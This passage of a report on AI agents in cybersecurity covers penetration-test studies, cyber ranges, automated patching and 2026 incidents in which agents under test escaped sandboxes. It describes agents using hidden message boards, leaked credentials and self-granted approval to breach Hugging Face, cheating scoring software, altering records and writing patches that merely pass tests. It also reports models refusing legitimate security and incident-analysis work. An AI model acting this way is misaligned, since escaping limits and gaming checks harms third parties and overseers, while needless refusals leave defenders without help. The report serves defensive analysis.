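Three other agents found nothing. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the security agent MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, another security agent, stalled while mapping the network. ARTEMIS used some of the same models as the agents that refused, but it did not refuse. Jones reports that the team gave the models detailed security instructions and used no special tricks to get around their safety training. This is worrying for any company that relies on a model's refusals to keep its agents from doing harm.

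On the university's network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the scaffold seems to matter a great deal. The scaffold made little difference on Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. This fits the researchers' explanation that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and mainly helps a model organise long tasks on a large network. But each set-up was run only once on the university's network, so some of the gaps may be luck.

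### False positives and missed flaws

The professionals made 71 submissions in total, and only 2 were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS together made 22, of which 7 were invalid, even though the triage module had already checked them.

ARTEMIS tried a default password on a web page, received the reply "200 OK" and wrongly reported a successful login. The site had rejected the password and redirected ARTEMIS to the login page, and the reply meant only that this page had loaded. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login form again. An automatic check that only repeats the request would get the same reply and could make the same mistake.

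ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows computer through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS also found TinyPilot, but searched for known problems with the software, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to keep working on a weakness to see how much further they could get.

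Working without a browser also helped ARTEMIS once. An old Dell server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load its management page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS set a command-line tool to ignore the certificate problem and logged in with a default password.

The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that it had missed and people had found. They gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength and up to two hours for each level of hint. It found every flaw at least once, but needed the strongest hint to find one of them, a database flaw that exposed users' login details. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's main problem was recognising where a flaw might be, rather than exploiting it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the agent had only one attempt at each level.

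### What it cost

The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour.

The human and agent figures both leave out costs that a bank would pay. The $60 is based on the average salary of a US penetration tester, about $125,000 a year, and excludes overheads and a consultancy's profit. The agent's figures cover only model fees, not the researcher who watched each session, the IT employee who watched the network or whoever checked the submissions. An agent that needs a full-time observer doesn't save much labour, so most of the savings depend on whether an organisation can safely reduce supervision.

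### One network, ten professionals

Results from one university network with mostly Unix machines are a poor guide to how the agent would perform at a bank that runs mainly Windows. Ten professionals were too few for meaningful statistical tests, and their scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, so recruiting ten different people could easily have changed the agent's rank. The winner had also studied the network from outside before receiving the virtual machine.

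Ten hours is short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. The limit may have favoured ARTEMIS, which can start several investigations at once, while a person needs time to learn how a network is laid out. Most of the flaws the professionals found were each found by only one or two of them, so no single person or agent came close to covering the network in the time allowed.

The defenders also knew about the test. When the university's security tools flagged an action that would normally have been blocked, IT staff approved it by hand. The study therefore measures how well the testers found and exploited weaknesses, but provides almost no evidence about whether they could have avoided detection.

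The comparison may not be fully independent either. Gray Swan sells AI security testing, and OpenAI helped fund the work. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues write that they designed a second version of their scaffold after analysing how the third-placed contestant had worked. If that version came second, its design drew indirectly on a competitor's work on the same network. The researchers did publish their code and a list of every finding, so others can examine the result and try the agent elsewhere.

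### Simulated networks in 2026

ARTEMIS uses models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at this work. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

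In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. This was a better sign of progress, because no model had done it before.

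AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models started without login details and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research department. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, but on 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

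Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. One of Windows' protections was also off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. A configuration error let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside.

Both ranges also lacked a security operations centre (SOC). Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI investigated alerts or responded to the attack. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the earlier range imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. An agent there could scan every machine and guess thousands of passwords without consequence. On a defended network, a single alert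 could lead the SOC to isolate the agent's machine and end the attack, and a 15-hour attack gives the SOC plenty of time to respond.

A live network also has real users, forgotten machines and services that look vulnerable but aren't. In a range like The Last Ones, the designers have made sure that a route exists, and the agent either completes it or doesn't. ARTEMIS had to decide what counted as a weakness, and it was often wrong. An advantage of ranges is that researchers can repeat the same attack many times without endangering anybody. The Stanford study ran each set-up only once, and its defenders also let the attacks proceed.

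Newer models may not have improved much at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 52% on a set of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's scores for attacking networks and exploiting flaws rose to 100%. The model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, doesn't regard Zero Energy as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help, Help Net Security reports. Many companies have weaker security than the simulation.

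### Dividing a test between agents and people

These results are good enough for the bank to give agents much of the repetitive work. An agent can scan the network every week, try known flaws and default passwords, follow up every lead and repeat an attack after someone has fixed the weakness. Few organisations could pay people to do this continuously. The annual test by professionals would still be worthwhile, because people found serious flaws that ARTEMIS missed.

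People also have to set the scope and enforce it with network filters. ARTEMIS stayed within its limits, but in July 2026 agents in one of AISI's evaluations took unsanctioned action against real organisations, as its *Incident Report* describes. Within the scope, the bank can pre-authorise scans at a safe speed, but an exploit that might crash a payment server or change customer records should wait for approval.

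Someone must then confirm the findings before developers act on them. About one in five reports from the mixed version of ARTEMIS was wrong, which is manageable when one person has eleven reports to check. If the bank runs agents across its whole network every week, checking could become the main cost of the programme.

Judging business impact requires knowledge of the organisation, which both an AI agent and an outside professional may lack. ARTEMIS rated access to an environmental monitoring system as high severity, but the final assessment was low. One professional gave only an informational rating to a directory server that exposed 27,000 users, but the final rating was critical. The bank should therefore leave the final rating to employees who know what each system holds and what would stop working without it.

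## The 2026 incidents in which AI security tests reached real organisations

During the ARTEMIS test, a researcher watched every session and could cut the agent's connection. Other tests in 2026 were less well controlled. Agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI acted on systems outside the test, some of which belonged to organisations that had not agreed to take part. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and the company testing the agents both published detailed accounts, and outside investigators examined the agents' records.

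### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to find and exploit a software flaw. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in its products. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

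OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the escape to this server. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server, and some used it to get online. In late June, agents being tested on ExploitGym gained administrator access to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and did not act on others.

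| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's collapse | OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
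| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI investigated, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The rebuild closed one route to the internet, but by 8 July agents had found another and set up a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

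The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from these 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found an answer. Because it made no such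 check, the attack gained them nothing.

The agents did little harm for the access they had, and an attacker with other aims could have used it to do much more. Hugging Face said in a statement, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. They also read records of search queries. Elsewhere, they stored stolen data in somebody's account at an unnamed company and took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

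OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were online again, and it did not stop them immediately. After the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Then, at 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account on the package server.

The full extent of the agents' activity may still be unknown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* carries a later Reuters report that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found agents using two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face on 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed one part of this, that agents used an exposed credential to look for a file. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that the May probing led to a breach. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, so its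 account is probably incomplete.

### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage security alerts. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system revealed the break-in by connecting several signals. But the company's later technical timeline, as described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, also reports failures. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, and nobody had a full view of it while the agents were at work. AI-assisted triage probably found the attack late.

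The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. They last acted on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut off their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The team also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Hugging Face does not credit AI with any of this containment work, but it gives AI a large part in the investigation that followed, which covered more than 17,000 recorded actions. AI agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The list of credentials was especially important because the intruder could have used any stolen credential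 that the team failed to replace to get back in. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the attacking agents had encoded their traffic.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face has an interest in recommending open models because its business depends on them, but a bank could easily meet the same refusal during an attack. A bank should therefore choose a model for investigations in advance and test it on real attack logs.

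### AISI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

Also in July, agents in an AISI evaluation took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

The risk grows with repeated runs, as it does with repeated prompt injections. If each run independently had an 8.2% chance of an unsanctioned action, a bank would have a 43% chance of seeing none in ten rehearsals, but about a 99% chance of at least one in a year of weekly tests. The true rate would depend on the model, the task and the network.

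On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The delay between the first of these tests and the disclosure suggests that a developer can overlook a breach for months if the victim doesn't report it. Further cases followed at Meta in August and at Google in September.

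### Misconfigured tests and agents that disregard limits

An agent can attack a real company while following its instructions. A tester might leave a connection open or enter the wrong address, and the agent might reasonably think that the target is part of the exercise. Better checks before the test can prevent this. A different failure occurs when an agent runs into a limit and works around it. Preventing that requires barriers that hold even when the agent tries to get past them.

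The OpenAI case is clearly of the second kind, although weaknesses in the set-up made it easier. One agent found a way past the OpenAI network controls that blocked it from the internet. Another wrote in its reasoning, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and noted that this was arguably unauthorised, but that the goal was a solution. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part. An organisation therefore can't assume that because one agent behaves well, the next copy will too.

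OpenAI had given its agents only brief, generic instructions. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even if this had reduced the number of attacking agents from 700 to 7, those 7 could still have shared what they found with the rest.

In one exchange, an agent was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its task did not cover them. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval gate does not work if an agent can supply the approval, so the software that carries out an action should accept approval only through a channel that agents cannot access.

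In Anthropic's case, the evidence supports misconfiguration as the main cause. AISI's count establishes that agents did things their testers had not allowed, but not whether the agents recognised this. In the Meta and Google cases, it is safe to conclude only that the limits around the tests failed. Showing that the agents disregarded those limits would require the agents' instructions and a record of what they did when something blocked them.

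### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its sandboxes and stopped all use of the research model that had led the attack. It now runs risky code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and is developing a tool that can stop every run of a given test across the company. It also requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

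OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. There are two reasons to discount this claim. OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitoring should do well on that incident. An earlier alert also might not have prevented the breach, because staff received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

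Changing the default may therefore matter more than faster alerts. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If its alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have required responders to pause the test, because nobody could show that it was safe.

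Half an hour is still a long time, given that on 11 July only 26 minutes passed between the first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server and the appearance of working credentials on the agents' message board. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to send the alert. It is developing software to end a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

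Stopping a test is a good candidate for a pre-authorised action because, if the alert was false, the organisation only loses some computing time and has to run the test again. If the alert was real and the software waited for approval, the agent could break into another company before anyone answered. Restarting the test is riskier, so a person should decide whether to do it. People at OpenAI made that decision on 7 July, but they did not know about the message board, so the person who approves a restart also needs to know how the agents got out.

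### The European rules for live tests led by people

European banks already have rules for attacking live systems safely. TIBER-EU, a framework from the EU's central banks, covers red-team exercises on these systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to run such tests, normally at least once every three years. The European Central Bank updated TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA.

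A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Its members know about the attack, but the bank's defenders don't, so their response is realistic. The control team proposes which systems the testers will target, and the regulator must approve the scope. If a supplier's systems are included, the supplier has to take part. The testers report their progress at least once a week. The control team can suspend the test if it endangers an important service. It can also tell the defenders that the attack is a test if they are about to shut down the payment system to keep out a supposed criminal.

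Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's public admission, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

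DORA's arrangements can't simply be transferred to AI agents, because they rely on testers who work at human speed and can be reached by phone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and finished their work there in three days, before a first weekly report would have been due. But DORA's allocation of responsibility is worth copying. For every test, a few named people would know what the agents may attack, be able to tell test traffic from a real intrusion, and have the authority to stop the test.

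### What to require before an AI penetration test

ExploitGym was not supposed to reach any live system. A bank that runs an AI agent on its own network takes a greater risk from the start, because the agent needs access to real machines. The bank should have five protections in place before the agent starts.

1. **Network limits that the agent can't change.** A filter outside the agent's machine should block every address that is not on the approved list, and a second, independent filter should catch what the first one misses. The bank also has to examine every shared service that the agent can use, such as a software server or a web cache, because OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were allowed to reach. Before the test, someone should try to escape by the same routes.

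2. **Credentials that expire.** SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials with the fewest possible permissions. Each agent should have its own, valid only during the agreed hours, so that the logs show which agent did what. OpenAI had given many of its runs the same credential. Expiry offers no protection against passwords that other organisations have left exposed, which is another reason to have the filters.

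3. **Live monitoring.** Somebody who knows the scope should watch the test, with software to help if there are more agents than a person can follow. The logs must be out of the agents' reach. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their work to deceive the scoring software, although OpenAI found that they had not changed the logs its monitors used.

4. **A stop that works.** One command should end every agent's process, close its network connections and cancel its credentials. The bank should rehearse this, because agents may have left something behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 message-board repositories. On 29 July they found one more version of a model from the same family still running.

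5. **A contact for third parties.** Suppliers and hosting companies should have a number that someone on the control team answers at any hour. The bank should also keep a list of the addresses and accounts its agents use. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and a staffed contact could have told them what it was before they spent days investigating an unknown attacker. If an agent does reach an outsider, the bank should call them immediately and hand over the log of everything it touched.

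## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and after: finding and repairing software flaws

A penetration test produces a list of weaknesses that someone still has to repair. Between 2023 and 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Banks and hospitals depend on many such programs, and volunteers maintain a lot of them.

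Forty-two teams entered the challenge and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records. Each team's system worked through 53 tasks involving C and Java code over about 143 hours, and the teams could not intervene once the final began. Each system had a budget of up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

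### Search, proof, repair and test

In some tasks the system had to examine a whole program, and in others only a recent change to one. The seven systems differed a good deal, but most worked roughly like this:

1. The system searches for flaws. A fuzzer, a program that feeds the target huge numbers of altered inputs, watches for crashes. Language models read the code, point to suspicious places and write scripts that produce inputs in the format the target expects.
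2. It proves that a flaw is real by producing an input that triggers it, such as a malformed PDF that crashes a PDF reader.
3. A language model receives the crash report and the relevant code, works out the cause and writes a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw).
4. The system rebuilds the program, tries the triggering input again and runs the project's own tests. If the program still crashes or a test fails, the model gets the result and tries again.

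Fuzzing is decades old, so Zhang and colleagues tested how many flaws it could find on its own. In their laboratory, it found 30 of the 40 flaws the organisers had planted in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs usually have to follow stricter rules. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and the researchers attribute this mainly to language models.

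### Results of the final

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

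The totals count a flaw if any team found it, so no single system did this well. The planted flaws also weren't especially hard to find, since one basic technique could find about half of them. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crippled two of Team Atlanta's closest rivals.

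DARPA's slides, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define its cost of about $152 per task as the cost of one success of any kind, including finding an input that triggers a flaw or correctly judging someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. The second figure overstates what a single user would pay, because several teams often paid to repair the same flaw.

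After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million in prizes for work on important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### Why repair suits automation

An AI system that repairs software works on a copy of the program, where a bad patch harms nobody, so it can fail many times before it succeeds. An AI in a security operations centre can't try isolating a copy of a laptop first to see whether the laptop is really infected.

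An input that triggers the flaw is also much better evidence than an AI's opinion. ARTEMIS mistook a reloaded login page for a successful login, but a program that crashes every time it opens a certain file has a fault regardless of the model's assessment. This check can still miss real flaws. One planted flaw appeared only on the second run, so systems that ran the input once discarded a correct finding.

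Automation works best here before someone releases the patch. After that, the quality of the tests matters a great deal.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. Claude Code's patches were wrong in 20 of 53 cases (38%) and the other agent's in 26 of 57 (46%).

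Some patches hid the symptom. Where a program could loop endlessly, an agent would add an arbitrary limit on repetitions and leave the faulty logic in place. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. Still others changed what the program did. One was supposed to reject dangerous links in an archive but rewrote them instead, and no existing test covered that behaviour. A few patches introduced new bugs.

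The two best teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Even at 16%, a batch of ten patches has about an 83% chance of containing at least one wrong patch, if errors are independent. Shellphish, another finalist, submitted no wrong patches. It fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting, but it also filtered its patches strictly and repaired far fewer flaws than the winner.

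These agents used models from early 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they don't improve a project's tests. A wrong patch may also do more harm than an open bug report, because people believe the flaw is gone and stop looking. DARPA's organisers seem to have understood this, as they checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, as *PatchIsland* (2026) notes.

### CodeMender and Project Glasswing

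In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, its own agent for repairing software flaws. The company had contributed 72 of the agent's fixes to open-source projects in six months, and its researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. The count of 72 includes only successes, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. It began in April 2026, when the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't see how many of these the partners have repaired. Mozilla is an exception; it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version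 150 of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an older Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Six outside security companies try to reproduce what the models find, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that if its tools produce a possible patch, the company labels it and offers to work on a proper one with the maintainer, who decides what to release.

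Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard. The table's May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard's text in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

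Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about 3 patches a day, so the number of reports without a patch tripled. The share of reports with a patch still doubled, from 6% to 12%, and some reports will never need one.

Reviewing possible flaws before reporting them is just as slow. By November the outside companies had examined 6,376 of the 37,966. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without that independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. This saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

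### How many of the findings matter

The outside companies confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the code. Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

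Garrity, Glasswing's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen checked this against Anthropic's figures and concluded that the criticism rests partly on a misreading. The 217 comes from a public ledger that covers only some of the findings, while the dashboard lists 629 patches. Most of the 37,966 findings have never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them yet. Garrity's complaint that Anthropic's records are inconsistent is better supported.

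He also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the findings are trivial, because attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities overall. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports about 95,000 new catalogue entries for the year, about 200 of them on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

### One maintainer's year

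The program curl transfers data over the internet, and Apple and Microsoft ship it with their operating systems. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about bug reports made with AI as they went from useless to mostly accurate.

At the start of 2026 he was still complaining about worthless AI reports, according to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026), and curl left the reporting platform HackerOne for a time. By May nearly all the reports described real problems, but they kept arriving at the same pace, according to Anderegg's *On curl and Mythos* (2026). Better reports didn't necessarily mean less work, since a maintainer can quickly dismiss a worthless report but has to investigate and fix a real bug.

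In July the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts, Stenberg (2026) describes their relief at being able to review new features and work on neglected code again. He thinks the pause did users no harm, though he admits it's too early to know.

The clearest test came in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that ask for it. One automated email delivered 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

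| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with advice that would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

The email had called all 45 reports vulnerabilities; 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but far too long, and thinks they present bugs as security problems much too readily. No user had ever run into most of these bugs.

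A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a person had to work through the report and write the fix, and 11 of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published his post. He suggested that curl might leave the programme if the findings remained so trivial. A system that automatically applied the advice in the wrong report would have made curl less secure, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge of merging patches.

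Companies repair their own code faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, and explains the difference partly by noting that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Paying maintainers for their time might therefore do more good than another scanner. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

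### Does automatic repair favour defenders?

Optimists argue that software contains a limited number of flaws, and that defenders can search their own code before release and permanently remove the flaws they find, so attackers can't exploit them later. Anthropic expects this in the long run but considers the present dangerous, because flaws are found quickly and repaired slowly. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, by Aybars Tuncdogan, also places the main danger in the period before defenders adapt.

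Attackers can buy the same kind of search. In October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the core of Linux and obtained 948 working attacks that give an ordinary account full control of the machine. They cost roughly $1,279 each, according to Hackaday. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already identified. They now release fixes more often, because a flaw that one person has kept quiet may not stay secret for long.

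Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack organisations that have not yet installed it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation in which AI turns new patches into working attacks without human help. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install an update and attackers need 7 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The bank is exposed for 23 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, even if another AI wrote the patch in 45 minutes.

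Repairs can be slow to install for reasons that have little to do with writing code. Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux that an attacker could exploit over the network without logging in. Linux's developers released a repair that changed four lines in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the kind of connection involved. Hackaday explains that to fix Java4Shell, a flaw disclosed in November, an organisation has to replace Java everywhere it runs, including inside every packaged application.

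Sometimes the organisation can't install the fix. A large US power company asked Stenberg to update an old curl file that its scanner had flagged on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because another application had put the file there and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

The number of patches makes this harder. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. The bank can't test every patch with equal care, so it should start with patches for flaws that attackers already use. US federal agencies had only three days to fix one such flaw in OpenSSH.

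Automatic repair helps defenders most when the same company writes the patch and installs it. Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers without waiting for customers. For software that a bank installs itself, faster repair helps only if the bank also tests and installs patches faster.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Customers get patches sooner, but they, rather than an engineer, must decide whether a patch is good enough to install. The bank could reasonably install such a patch on a server that attackers are actively targeting, after trying it on a copy. For its other machines, it should wait for the review and then install the update in stages. In the bank's own code, an agent can search for flaws, write patches and run tests on a copy without asking anyone, but a developer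 who knows what the program is supposed to do should approve each patch before release.

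## Microsoft Security Copilot: AI that advises analysts

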